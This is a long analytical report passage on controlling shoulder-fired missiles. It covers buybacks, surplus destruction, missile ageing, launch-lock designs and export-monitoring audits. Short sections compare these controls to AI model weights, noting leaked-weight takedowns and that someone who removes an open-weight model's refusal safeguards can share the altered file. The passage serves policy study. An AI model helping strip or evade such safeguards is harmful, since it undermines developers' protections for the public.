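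In the mid-1990s the CIA spent about as much buying back Stingers in Afghanistan as the rest of the US government gave the country in humanitarian aid. The money went to the warlords who were wrecking its cities. Alan Kuperman, who wrote a history of the Stinger transfers, told Slate that some sellers could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles.

In October 2001, as American troops prepared to enter Afghanistan, US intelligence estimated that the Taliban still had about 100 Stingers. Officials had tested some recovered missiles and found that they still worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. A source told Dawn that US forces then bought back 26 through a Pakistani tribesman in Kandahar, and that more than 200 were still missing. RFE/RL (2005) reported that a UN disarmament programme had collected only four by January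 2005, when the Afghan intelligence service began another buyback. By then, ageing batteries had made the remaining missiles less of a worry.

### Why Somalia was easier

In 1998 Eritrea reportedly gave Soviet-designed missiles to Hussein Aideed, a Somali warlord. The usual estimate is 43 missiles, though Aideed said 41 and other sources say as many as 45. American operatives bought back 41 of them in 2003 for a reported $500,000, or about $12,000 each.

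The Americans had to persuade only one person, because Aideed still had nearly all the missiles. They also knew roughly how many there were, so they could tell when they were almost finished. Aideed's 1999 truce with Ethiopia had also removed the main reason for keeping air defences. In Afghanistan, the CIA had to deal with many commanders, each of whom could wait for a better offer, and it could not be sure how many missiles they had in total.

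Schroeder describes two more buybacks, in Iraq and Chechnya, and both look more like Afghanistan than Somalia.

| Buyback | Missiles to recover | Holders | Price per missile | Known to have come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1990s | Hundreds, out of 1,000 to 2,500 supplied | Many rival commanders | $65,000 to $200,000 | No published count |
| Somalia, 2003 | 41 to 45 | One warlord | About $12,000 | 41 |
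| Iraq, from 2003 | Many of the 5,000 in government depots | Looters, insurgents and dealers | $500, plus $250 for a launcher | At least 300 |
| Chechnya, 2000s | Unknown | Guerrillas and others | Up to $1,000, depending on condition | Russia would not say |

Schroeder suspected that the low prices offered by the buybacks in Iraq and Chechnya were part of the problem, since insurgents who knew the black-market rate could wait for a better offer or sell elsewhere. Insurgents in both places also had a reason to keep their missiles, because they faced an enemy with an active air force.

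Even the Somali recovery may have come too late for some of the missiles. UN investigators thought that Aideed might have sold a few in Mogadishu before the American offer, and that the two fired at the Israeli airliner near Mombasa in 2002 might have been among them. If so, the programme recovered about 95 percent of the stock but missed the two used in that attack.

The buyback did not stop the supply of missiles either. According to UN monitors cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Somalia*, Eritrea, Iran and Syria sent new missiles to Somali Islamist forces in the second half of 2006, which all three governments denied. A disarmament drive soon afterwards reportedly collected only two of those missiles. In March 2007 attackers used two Iglas to shoot down a cargo plane leaving Mogadishu, killing all eleven crew. The Federation's *Missile Watch* reports that investigators traced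 another Igla found in Somalia to a batch that Russia had shipped to Eritrea in 1995.

### Destroying missiles before they escape

A government that still controls its missiles can destroy them cheaply. *Controlling the Most Dangerous Weapons*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts the cost as low as $100 per missile, about a thousandth of what the CIA was paying for a Stinger. At that rate, the $65 million budgeted for the buyback would have covered 650,000 missiles, about as many as Schroeder thought existed in the world.

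The United States has paid for most of this work. Its programmes had destroyed more than 8,155 missiles by 2004, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Said to Keep Bad Missile Records*. Schroeder counted at least 21,000 by early 2007, and other governments had promised to destroy 8,000 more. Defense Daily later reported a State Department total of over 32,500 in more than 30 countries.

In 2021 the State Department announced that it had helped to eliminate more than 41,000 weapons, a figure that often appears today as "over 40,000". The department's wording, quoted in Code and Dagger's *US Says It's Destroyed 40,000+ MANPADS, Global Threat Remains*, includes anti-tank missiles. The number of anti-aircraft missiles in the total is unknown.

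Even 41,000 would be only 5 to 8 percent of the 500,000 to 750,000 missiles that Schroeder thought remained in the world's arsenals. But which missiles they were matters more than their share of the total. Most missiles are in national stockpiles, and some of these stockpiles are so well guarded that theft is very unlikely. Destroying the missiles in them would do little to keep missiles from terrorists. In Liberia, by contrast, American officials found 38 missiles in the compound of the former president, Charles Taylor, and one official called these the worst-secured they had ever seen. The next day they found four more in an unguarded shed.

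Destruction needs the owner's consent, and governments often refuse. Some want the missiles for air defence or hope to sell them, and others suspect that American inspectors are there to gather intelligence. Nicaragua had 2,000 missiles and faced little threat from the air, but its programme stopped in late 2004, when a legislature led by old opponents of the United States gave itself the power to block it. In Bolivia, American intelligence officers and local officials secretly took about 28 missiles out of the country without the government's approval, and the next president promised to punish the officials responsible. US law also bars this kind of aid to Iran, North Korea and Syria, where Washington might most like to see missiles destroyed.

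Libya fell between a surplus programme and a buyback, because the missiles had belonged to a government but militias had looted many of them. Andrew Shapiro, the American official in charge of the effort, said in 2012 that Qaddafi had accumulated about 20,000, so the 5,000 that the multinational team dealt with were about a quarter of the total. Air strikes had destroyed some of the others in their bunkers and militias had kept some, but nobody knew how many of each. By 2021 the United States had spent more than $49 million on removing missiles and other munitions in Libya, or up to $10,000 for each missile the team secured. Destroying the missiles while Qaddafi's army still had them would have cost far less, if he had been willing.

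### What gun buybacks show

Missile programmes are too few and too secret to study statistically, but there have been hundreds of gun buybacks. The most studied is Australia's. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australian governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, tightened licensing and paid owners for the guns they had to give up. Owners handed in about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the country's stock.

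Gun deaths in Australia fell after the 1996 reforms, but they had already been falling, so the debate is about whether the reforms sped up the decline. *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms* (Chapman, Alpers and colleagues, 2006) compared the trends before and after. It found that gun suicides fell faster after the reforms, by a statistically significant margin. The change for gun homicides was weaker and could have been chance. The paper also counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the ten and a half years after.

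Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected the earlier trend forward and compared later deaths with the projection. Gun suicides were below it, but gun homicides were not. Lee and Suardi (2010), in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, searched for breaks in the trend without assuming when one had occurred, and found no large effect on either kind of death.

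All three studies rely on national totals, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the reforms from those of other changes in Australia in the late 1990s. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared states, because residents of some states handed in many more guns per person than others. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent, without a significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for gun homicides was about as large but much less precise.

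An 80 percent fall is a lot to expect from removing a fifth of the guns. It is a little easier to believe because the number of households with a gun fell by nearly half, according to the same study. But Australia has only eight states and territories, so one unusual state can shift the result a long way.

Chapman, Alpers and Jones returned to the question in 2016 with data up to 2013. Gun deaths fell by about 3 percent a year before the reforms and 4.9 percent a year after. But suicides and homicides by other means had also started to fall, and by more, so the researchers said they could not tell whether the reforms were responsible.

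The evidence that Australia's reforms reduced gun suicides is fairly good, although Lee and Suardi would dispute it. There is only weak evidence for or against an effect on gun homicides, because Australia had fewer than 100 of them in most years and only a very large effect would be detectable. None of the studies can separate the effect of the buyback from the effects of the ban and licensing rules that came with it.

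City buybacks in the United States are much weaker programmes. They are voluntary, they usually pay little, and the seller can legally buy another gun the next day. In *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) studied more than 300 buybacks from 1991 to 2015, comparing gun crime in those cities with gun crime elsewhere, before and after. They found no reduction in gun crime and could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fall of more than 1.3 percent in the following year. Death records also showed no reduction in gun homicides or suicides.

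The result is precise, but the study has two limits. Its crime figures come from a national reporting system that many police departments had not yet joined, so the cities it covers may not be typical. Most of these buybacks also collect few guns compared with the number in the city, so a large change in the crime rate would be surprising. The study is good evidence against buybacks as cities actually run them, but it provides little evidence about a programme on Australia's scale.

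### Why money attracts the wrong weapons

Someone who owns a missile will sell it if the offer is higher than what the missile is worth to them. Broken missiles are worth almost nothing to their owners, so buyback programmes collect those first. They then collect missiles from people who no longer need them, and last from people who have a use in mind for theirs.

To see how much this can matter, suppose there are 100 missiles, 40 of which no longer work. The owners of the 60 working missiles value them at amounts spread evenly between zero and $200,000, and the buyer cannot tell which missiles work.

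| Offer per missile | Broken ones returned | Working ones returned | Working ones still out | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40 | 15 | 45 | $2.75 million |
| $100,000 | 40 | 30 | 30 | $7 million |
| $180,000 | 40 | 54 | 6 | $16.9 million |

At $100,000 per missile, the buyer can report recovering 70 percent of the missiles, but half of the working ones are still out. Raising the offer to $180,000 brings in 24 more and leaves six with the people who most want to keep them. The increase adds nearly $10 million to the total cost, or over $400,000 for each additional missile, because everyone who would have sold for less also gets the higher price.

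The Afghan programmes seem to have run into this problem. The service that restarted the buying in 2005 offered to take Stingers whether or not they worked, according to The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*. Jim O'Halloran, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, told RFE/RL that very few Stingers were rumoured to have come back in the earlier round, but that many other kinds of missile had. One farmer brought in a handcart full of these other missiles and left in an expensive car.

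A buyer can test each missile before paying, or pay by condition as Russia did in Chechnya, but both require technicians and give sellers a reason to go elsewhere. Buying broken missiles still has some value, since one may come with a gripstock that somebody else needs.

The price can also rise because owners who expect a better offer next year have a reason to wait, and each increase strengthens that expectation. By Dawn's figures, someone who turned down $65,000 in the early 1990s could have sold for nearly twice as much a decade later. A standing offer also makes it less risky for dealers to buy missiles, because they know they can resell them. Dealers couldn't have new Stingers made, but older Soviet-designed missiles were available from many countries.

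Higher prices do keep missiles from some terrorists, an advantage that critics of the Afghan programme tend to leave out. Many terrorist cells could not find $200,000 for one missile. Iran or a drug cartel could, so the protection is strongest against the poorest buyers.

Australia avoided most of these problems by making it illegal to keep the banned guns. Owners could not hold out for a higher price or legally buy another gun of the same kind. The CIA had no such power over Afghan commanders, and nobody has it over a guerrilla group that is still fighting.

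### Taking down a file

The seller of a file keeps the original, so an open offer to buy back model weights would encourage people to make more copies to sell.

Ransomware gangs already run a version of this trade when they steal a company's data and promise to delete it for a fee. When the UK's National Crime Agency took over the servers of one such gang, LockBit, in February 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had paid.

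Removing a model file from a hosting site is the closest equivalent to recovering a weapon, but it mainly hinders casual users. It involves no payment, so it doesn't create the price problems that buybacks do. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Programs that fetched the file from that address stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy, which was not hard to find.

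Takedowns are less effective against people looking for a particular model. In March 2023 someone used a file-sharing network to leak the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. The first people to download a leaked model are likely to be the ones who want it most, like the last six missile owners in the example above.

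A developer also cannot tell how much a takedown has achieved. After the Somali purchase, the Americans could say that two missiles, or perhaps four, were unaccounted for. A hosting site can count downloads, but each download can be copied any number of times. If a search finds no copies, that shows only that nobody is offering one publicly.

Something like the Somali case might still be possible for model weights if they have leaked to only one known holder, such as a partner company. The developer could demand deletion under a contract and search the partner's machines. It would have to act within hours or days, whereas the Americans reached Aideed five years after Eritrea did. It would also have to trust that nobody had made a private copy.

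Surplus destruction is a more useful precedent than buybacks for AI developers, who have their own surplus, such as old model versions, test copies and files left on unused servers. Deleting these files costs almost nothing and leaves fewer copies for a thief to find, though it would not satisfy an outside inspector.

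## Tests of ageing missiles and designs for launch locks

A group that holds a missile not recovered by a buyback may still be unable to use it. The missile may have decayed or lack a part, or nobody in the group may know how to fire it. Engineers have also proposed locks that would stop a stolen missile from working, and one manufacturer sells missiles with such locks.

### How long a missile lasts

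The two missiles used in the Mombasa attack were 28 years old, although people often assume that lost missiles soon expire. StrategyPage, a military news site, predicted that nobody would ever again use any of the Stingers left in Afghanistan, because it expected the battery unit to last a few years and the rocket motor 15. RANE's *Man-Portable Air Defense Systems* (2010), an analysis from a risk-intelligence company, mentions research that puts the limit set by the battery at about 22 years.

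Such figures usually describe shelf life, which is how long a manufacturer recommends storing a weapon. A missile's lifespan, which is how long it actually works, can be much longer. According to Schroeder, published shelf lives for the Strela-2M range from 10 to 22 years, while US government documents give more than 25 years for some early missiles.

The strongest evidence of a long lifespan comes from Peru. In 2019 Colin King, a bomb-disposal specialist, and his team examined the Peruvian military's Strela-2M missiles from 1971 and tested several components. The batteries gave the correct voltage for at least 15 minutes, far longer than a launch takes. King judged the missiles fully functional after 48 years in basic storage without maintenance. He thought this was normal for weapons of that era, "provided they've been kept in dry storage". Schroeder mentions tests of components but no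 launch, so the team could have missed a fault that appears only in flight.

Other inspections provide weaker evidence that old missiles can still work. In 2013 international experts tested components of decades-old Libyan Strela-2Ms and found some still serviceable. Drew Prater, a former US bomb-disposal technician, examined about three dozen illicit missiles in South Asia in 2006, including Strela-2 types. He found no sign of refurbishment and no noticeable decay, either outside or on X-rays, although X-rays cannot show whether a battery still works.

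Syrian rebels, by contrast, told the journalist C. J. Chivers in 2012 that none of the 50 Strela-2-type missiles they had seized from an army base worked, though three of four Igla-1s did. No technician confirmed this. The 50 missiles came from one base and had probably been kept in the same conditions, so they are closer to one observation than to 50. Age may also have contributed, since the Igla-1 entered service more than a decade after the Strela-2.

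But age cannot be the main explanation. The Peruvian missiles were 48 years old, older than any Strela-2 in Syria could have been in 2012, and the Chinese FN-6s that failed in Syrian rebels' hands were much newer than either. Storage and handling are a better explanation, because damp, direct sunlight and vibration all damage components, and looted missiles have probably been exposed to all three.

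Schroeder asked Prater how likely a Strela-2 from the 1970s would be to work today. Prater thought it highly likely if the missile had been kept in a climate-controlled depot with regular maintenance. In the Middle East or North Africa, he thought it "likely" for a missile in a buried cache but only "possible" for one in an ordinary building. This is one man's judgement, and it is a little surprising that he rated burial above storage in a building. Perhaps a buried missile stays out of the sun and is not moved around.

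Recent launches confirm that some old Strela-2 types still fly, but decay can make a missile less likely to hit its target even if it launches. Schroeder thinks it may be impossible to know what share of the region's old missiles no longer work.

### Missing parts and missing skills

Armed groups have made replacements for missile batteries, whose failure was expected to put old missiles out of use. Nearly all the launchers in the recent pictures that Schroeder published had a replacement battery. Factory batteries may have run out or died, or the groups may prefer replacements that last longer.

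Later models may expire more reliably. According to the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a brief on missile locks, armed groups had by then replaced batteries only for Strela-2 types, which need no coolant. StrategyPage's argument about Stingers relied on their need for coolant. But the StrategyPage article also mentions reports that the CIA had fitted new batteries to recovered Stingers and found that some worked, so a government could presumably do this for a group it supports.

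A lack of gripstocks has also limited some groups. None of the Igla-S tubes that the RSF has shown in Sudan had a gripstock attached, Schroeder reports, and looters in Libya also lacked gripstocks for that model.

The Darfur rebels got little use out of their Iglas because they lacked training. It is hard for a group to train itself, because each practice shot uses up a missile. The RSF seems to have had less trouble. A former air force captain appears in several of its posts with different missiles, and videos and reports suggest that its fighters have shot down aircraft. A lack of training is therefore a better safeguard against groups without former soldiers, and hardly one at all when a sponsor sends instructors with the missiles, as Pakistan did for the Afghans.

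### RAND's case for locks

Decay, missing parts and poor training stop only some groups, so a deliberate limit is attractive. RAND made a detailed case for one in *Stealing the Sword* (2007), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security on keeping advanced weapons from terrorists.

The study follows a weapon from the factory through depots to the battlefield and disposal. In a depot, simple procedures can improve security a lot at little cost. For example, guards can store launchers and ammunition separately, so that a thief has to reach both. Separate storage no longer works near the front, where soldiers need complete, ready-to-fire weapons. RAND also doubted that procedures alone could prevent the loss of small numbers of weapons, and a terrorist group needs only a few. Technical use controls would protect weapons in these situations.

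The closest existing device was the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. A good one also ensures that breaking into one weapon does not help with the next. Soldiers under attack can't wait for a code from headquarters, so RAND proposed a less restrictive lock for conventional weapons. An authorised unit would enable a batch of weapons before an operation. The weapons would work normally for a set time or within a set area, then switch themselves off.

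RAND intended such a lock to stop individuals and groups with little outside help. RAND thought a government with good laboratories could probably defeat it, and that a lock strong enough to resist a government would make the weapon too costly and complicated. James Bonomo, the study's first author, said in RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007) that terrorists might overcome the controls, but only with significant effort, and that the altered weapons would probably be unreliable.

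That unreliability is central to RAND's argument. Terrorist groups want their attacks to succeed, because they lose recruits and money when attacks fail. If a group cannot tell when or where a stolen weapon will switch itself off, it may decide to use a bomb instead. The argument is plausible, but RAND had no case of a locked conventional weapon to test it on. RAND also accepted that the deterrent largely disappears if a sponsoring government removes the lock before handing the weapon over. This is a very large exception for portable missiles, because most of the advanced ones held by armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa came through governments.

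RAND considered five kinds of weapon, including sniper rifles and anti-tank missiles, and recommended locks for only one, the GPS-guided mortar. Nobody had started developing the most worrying version, so there was still time to design a lock into it. It would need satellite navigation to hit its target, and the lock could use the same system to get the time and its position. Designers could build the lock into the guidance system, so that an unauthorised user would have only an ordinary, inaccurate mortar. Security forces also had no other good defence against GPS-guided mortars.

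Portable missiles were RAND's example of starting late. They had already spread widely, which left far fewer opportunities to control them.

### Fitting a lock to a missile

The Small Arms Survey worked through the options for a portable missile, using the Stinger as its example.

| Type of lock | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code or key | The soldier enters a code or carries a device that enables the missile for a set period | A thief may take the code or device as well |
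| Expiry date | The weapon compares today's date with a stored limit | A missile in storage has no power to run a clock |
| Location limit | A satellite receiver checks that the missile is in a permitted area | The receiver may need 15 minutes to find its position |
| Dated battery | The battery fails after a set time and works only with a matching gripstock | Supply takes so long that the battery might have to last one to five years |
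| Friend-or-foe unit | The device that identifies friendly aircraft also passes on permission to fire | The missile can currently fire without this device |

The main problem with a location limit is the time a satellite receiver needs to find its position. Stinger gunners train to activate the weapon, track a target and fire within 10 seconds, and the battery lasts only 45 seconds. A receiver could stay on standby, but the missile would then need another power source and more maintenance. A receiver can pick up the time from satellites almost at once, so an expiry date is more practical than a location limit, although it would not stop a thief who uses the missile straight away.

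According to the Survey, administering the locks might be harder than engineering them. Someone has to keep the equipment that renews the permissions. If the exporting government keeps it, the buyer's air defence depends on a foreign power during a war. If the buyer keeps it, looters may take it along with the missiles. Designers also have to decide whether several wrong codes should destroy the missile, which could happen through an honest mistake, or leave it intact, which would let a thief try again.

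Armies resist locks mainly because most of the drawbacks would fall on the military. A lock reduces the danger that someone will steal a missile and shoot down an airliner, where most of the victims would be civilians. But it adds some risk that the missile will not fire when an enemy helicopter appears, which is the worst outcome for a soldier. The army also has to pay for the design work, the codes and the special handling. RAND expected military planners to worry that locks would spread to other weapons. It thought governments would accept these drawbacks only if they saw the threat as serious and the locks as effective.

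Producing countries have also been under little pressure to add launch controls. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in 2003 to put them into newly designed missiles as the technology became available, but by 2015 most producing countries had not introduced a new model.

Protecting the aircraft instead would be expensive. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated that anti-missile equipment for more than 3,600 American airliners would cost $43 billion over 20 years, or roughly $12 million per plane. Locks would almost certainly cost less, but they affect only missiles built with them, whereas equipment on a plane can defend it against missiles already outside government control.

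The Survey also suggested a control that would not need codes. Newer seekers form an image of the target, so a missile might one day be built to recognise large airliners and not attack them. Armies might object to this too, since some military transport planes look much like airliners.

### Poland's coded missiles

By 2015 Poland had been exporting a portable missile with a secure lock for eight years, though the Survey believed that year that no such missile yet existed. *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021), a study by Conflict Armament Research, whose investigators trace weapons found in wars, reported in a footnote that the Polish government had confirmed that its Grom missiles have individual starting codes to prevent unauthorised use. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* drew attention to the footnote.

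The investigators had asked about two Grom launch tubes and a gripstock that turned up in eastern Ukraine after fighting in 2014 or 2015. Poland had sold them to Georgia in 2007. Georgian troops abandoned some Groms during their 2008 war with Russia, and Russian forces may have picked them up.

This is the closest thing to a public field test of a locked missile, and it shows little about how well the lock works. One tube still held its missile. The other was empty and had a battery unit attached, as if someone had fired it, which led The War Zone to ask how easily a user could bypass the lock. But Georgian troops fired many of their Groms in 2008, so the tube may have been empty before it left Georgia. If someone did fire it in Ukraine, Russian specialists could have removed the lock first, and RAND never expected a lock to stop a government.

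Mesko, which makes the Grom, now also sells a successor, the Piorun. In Defence24's *Polish Piorun MANPADS Exported to US and Provided to Ukraine*, a Mesko board member says the company's exported missiles have an authorisation system, which Mesko tightly controls. Mesko's product page, *PIORUN MANPADS*, says only that the launch mechanism "can be equipped with" one, so the lock is apparently optional.

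Armies have kept buying the Piorun. The United States ordered it, and Belgium's special forces received their first missiles in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *Piorun GROM-M MANPADS*. These sales only slightly weaken the argument that no serious army would accept a lock, because it is not public which customers have the lock or how often it has failed them. Schroeder told The War Zone that he hoped other manufacturers would learn from Poland's experience. He called use controls a last layer of defence on top of export rules and guarded depots.

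### What carries over to AI

A launch lock has to be in place before the missile leaves its maker or owner. RAND warned that controls added to a finished design are easier to get round, and new locks cannot help with the thousands of missiles already in circulation. The safeguards in an open-weight model also have to be in place before release, and experiments can test how well they survive retraining.

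A missile lock has two advantages that a released model's safeguards lack. A thief who defeats the lock on one missile must start again with the next, whereas someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered file, so one skilled person can do the work for everyone else. RAND also relied on the thief's uncertainty about whether the missile would work, because a group with only one cannot test it first. The user of a downloaded model can test it as often as they like and see at once whether it still refuses requests.

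A location limit would be easier to apply to autonomous weapon software than to a missile. A drone has power before take-off and has often already determined its position, so the limit would not cause the delay that makes it impractical for a missile. However, anyone able to edit the code could remove the limit.

Missiles do not reliably become unusable with age, and model weights do not decay at all. An old model becomes less dangerous only if the people it could harm improve their defences, and its developer cannot decide when that will happen or rely on it happening.

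## Compliance with missile and small-arms export rules

Most missile-exporting governments have accepted a set of export guidelines, one of which covers launch locks. The others cover who may buy a missile and how the buyer must look after it. Compliance has been uneven, and two of the best-documented failures are American.

### How the guidelines came about

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 33 member states, adopted the first version of its export standards for portable missiles in December 2000, two years before the Mombasa attack. President Clinton had set up a commission on aviation security after TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York in 1996. Portable missiles were a side issue in the commission's findings, but Schroeder writes that the findings were enough to start the State Department negotiating export standards.

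The 2000 text allowed exports only to governments and their authorised agents, which in effect banned arming rebels. This was a change for the United States. In the 1980s it refused to sell Stingers to Jordan and Saudi Arabia for fear of diversion, while the CIA gave hundreds to Afghan rebels. In separate negotiations on small arms, it still opposed any limit on supplying non-state groups.

After the Mombasa attack in November 2002, American diplomats took a six-point plan to several international forums. The G8 adopted its main points in June 2003. In December the Wassenaar states agreed on a stricter version of their guidelines, which ruled out private brokers and blanket licences, called for launch controls and required criminal penalties for breaking export laws. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted the same guidelines in 2004. Leaders of the Asia-Pacific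 Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) issued declarations on the missiles in Bangkok, Santiago and Busan between 2003 and 2005, according to *Man-Portable Air Defence Systems*, a handbook from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). The Organization of American States left launch controls out of its version but stated the ban on supplying non-state groups explicitly. By 2007, more than 95 countries had adopted some version of the guidelines.

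### What the 2007 text requires

The Wassenaar states amended their guidelines again in 2007, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes the amended text. Some of the guidelines' requirements are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Requirement | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A foreign government, or an agent it has specifically authorised, with an official end-user certificate | Very little |
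| Diversion risk | The exporter takes into account the risk of diversion and the buyer's ability to prevent it | The exporter decides how much risk is too much |
| Re-export | The buyer promises not to pass missiles on without the exporter's consent | The text sets no penalty for breaking the promise |
| Storage | Monthly counts, constant surveillance, two people present at every entry, missiles and firing mechanisms kept apart | The buyer may use other methods that protect the missiles equally well |
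| Checks | The exporter gets the opportunity to confirm that the buyer is keeping its promises | On-site inspection is optional |
| Launch controls | Producers add them to newly designed missiles | Only as the technology becomes available, and without making the weapon less effective for its lawful user |

A government can fully comply with the guidelines without ever inspecting an exported missile. In 2026 Schroeder listed important measures that the guidelines do not explicitly include, including yearly counts by serial number and selling unstable countries vehicle-mounted launchers instead of portable ones.

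The 2007 text also applies the re-export rule to missiles that a country builds under another's licence, but only if the agreement was made after that year's meeting. The rule would not have covered Iran's assembly of the Chinese QW-1, which had already begun, even if China had been a Wassenaar member.

### How one sale works

Export licences, sales contracts, storage rules and inspections each give the exporter a chance to prevent or notice diversion. The sale of a Stinger is a good example of how these controls work together, because American rules are among the strictest.

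*Licence.* The United States sells Stingers only from government to government and issues no commercial licences for them, although GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the State Department had reported five such licences to Congress. The State Department has to approve the buyer, and several other offices examine the request. Most other exporters would issue an individual licence at this stage, after checking the buyer's end-user certificate.

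Checking a certificate can take very little effort. In 2001 a broker bought 3,000 assault rifles from Nicaragua, supposedly for Panama's police, and delivered them to Colombian paramilitaries. Investigators concluded that one telephone call to Panama would have stopped the deal. By contrast, when traffickers working for an Angolan rebel group tried to buy Igla missiles with false certificates, Russian officials became suspicious and ended the negotiations before handing over any missiles.

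The two governments sign a contract, called a letter of offer and acceptance, that obliges the buyer to count its Stingers regularly and let American officials inspect them every year. The US Army then ships the missiles with a list of their serial numbers. The list goes to the American security assistance office in the buyer's country, and every later check depends on it.

A 2006 OSCE guide to missile storage recommends chaining the containers together in clusters of at least 225 kilograms, so that nobody can easily carry them off, and keeping them in concrete storehouses behind two fences. Schroeder knew of one army that stacked its missiles in the crawl space under a barracks because it expected the soldiers upstairs to hear a thief. American practice also had lapses. In 1987 auditors found Stingers in West Germany in light metal sheds with "Stinger" stencilled on the side.

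The core of end-use monitoring is a yearly inspection, in which American officials check the missiles against the inventory list and review the security of the building where they are stored. Inspections detect losses rather than prevent them, and a missile stolen just after one inspection could be missing for almost a year before the next. The buyer is supposed to report losses promptly, but a buyer that deliberately gave a missile away has no reason to do so.

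### What the 2004 audit found

GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) examined how well this worked in practice and found that the Defense Department could not say how many Stingers had been sold abroad since 1982. The Army's records showed 7,551 missiles, while a database at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages foreign arms sales, showed 8,331.

| Buyer | Army records | Agency database |
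|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2,295 | 2,352 |
| Denmark | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Japan | 871 | 1,025 |
| Italy | 611 | 885 |
| Greece | 408 | 500 |
| Pakistan | 120 | 120 |
| Bahrain | 69 | 139 |
| Egypt | 0 | 89 |
| All 17 buyers | 7,551 | 8,331 |

The difference of 780 missiles does not mean that 780 were missing, because the Army had reconstructed its figures from whatever paper records survived. Nobody had required the monitoring offices to keep shipping lists, and staff had probably thrown many away during drives to cut paperwork. In one country, inspectors found about 30 percent more Stingers than the Army thought it had sent there. A surplus is less alarming than a shortage, but inspectors relying on such incomplete records would not notice if unlisted missiles disappeared.

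Some American inspectors had to ask the buyer for the list of missiles to inspect. In 2003, the only available records of Japan's Stingers came from the Japanese government. Such an inspection can show that a buyer's records are consistent, but a dishonest buyer could leave a missile off the list before the inspectors arrived.

Inspections at the three offices the auditors visited varied as much as the records. One office had checked about 25 percent of the country's missiles in 2003, opening the cases to read the serial numbers. Another had checked about 75 percent, but opened only a tenth of the cases. The third reported a complete inventory, but had counted the cases without opening any. The percentage of missiles inspected is therefore not enough to compare how thoroughly the offices checked.

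The inspection rules had also changed twice. The Defense Department had inspected every exported Stinger until 1998, when it cut the requirement to 5 percent because buyers were already counting their own missiles twice a year. It restored the 100 percent requirement in 2003. The agency had kept only 18 annual inspection reports from 22 years of sales.

The department fixed some of these problems. According to GAO, the department set up a central database in 2005, covering sensitive weapons in 44 countries, and issued a checklist for Stinger inspections. It decided against a new record-keeping standard, saying that its manual was already detailed enough.

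The audit reported no case in which a buyer had transferred its Stingers to someone else, and the Small Arms Survey later found no Stingers outside government control in the Middle East and North Africa, where several of these buyers are. So the poor records seem to have done little harm, probably because the United States sold mostly to governments that wanted to keep their missiles.

### Stingers in Ukraine

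The war in Ukraine tested the improved system in a country that was firing its missiles every day. On 18 February 2022, six days after the State Department ordered most of its staff out of Kyiv, US European Command suspended inspections. Thousands of sensitive weapons then arrived with hardly any American checks. In October, the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General found that the department had too few people in the country to follow its own monitoring policy.

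American officials began counting weapons at supply hubs in a neighbouring country in July 2022 and later gave Ukrainian soldiers barcode scanners. In December the department changed its rules so that a country at war could report its own inventories. The change was practical, but it replaced outside inspection with the recipient's own reports.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) covers all the American equipment in Ukraine that needed special monitoring, including Stingers, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision devices. By June 2023 this equipment was worth $1.699 billion, and inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of it. In a random sample of 303 items sent through March 2023, American staff had counted 15 inside Ukraine and 47 at the hubs, and Ukrainian forces had counted 73. The department has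 kept the separate figures for Stingers secret.

A weapon was "overdue" if nobody had recorded an inventory of it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the previous count. An overdue weapon was not necessarily missing, and the evaluators said that looking for diversion was outside their task. Politicians did not always distinguish overdue weapons from missing ones. A memo on the evaluation from the Office of Senator Vance (2024) warned of misuse and theft, and pointed out that Ukrainian forces had not inventoried any of 68 Stinger gripstocks that should still have been in use.

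Missing gripstocks are a greater concern than missing missiles, which may have been fired in the war. Gripstocks are reusable, so their absence is a little harder to explain, although Russian fire destroyed some of them.

The records then improved quickly. The share of items with overdue inventories fell from 87 percent in February 2023 to 60 percent that June and 12 percent in May 2024, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The share fell mainly because Ukraine had begun sending quarterly reports by serial number. Some items came off the overdue list because they were located, and others because Ukraine had reported them fired, lost or destroyed.

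In those reports, Ukrainian forces listed 421 items as fired, lost or destroyed but later found that they still had them. These look like honest wartime mistakes, but they show that the Americans could not check such reports themselves. If someone had sold a Stinger and recorded it as fired, the entry would have looked like all the others.

The re-export rule was only partly effective. Between February 2022 and June 2023, the State Department authorised 14 countries to pass American weapons on to Ukraine after they asked for consent, as their contracts required. But the State Department did not always tell the defence officials who kept the database, which in 2024 still lacked inventory data for 30 percent of the items that had arrived this way.

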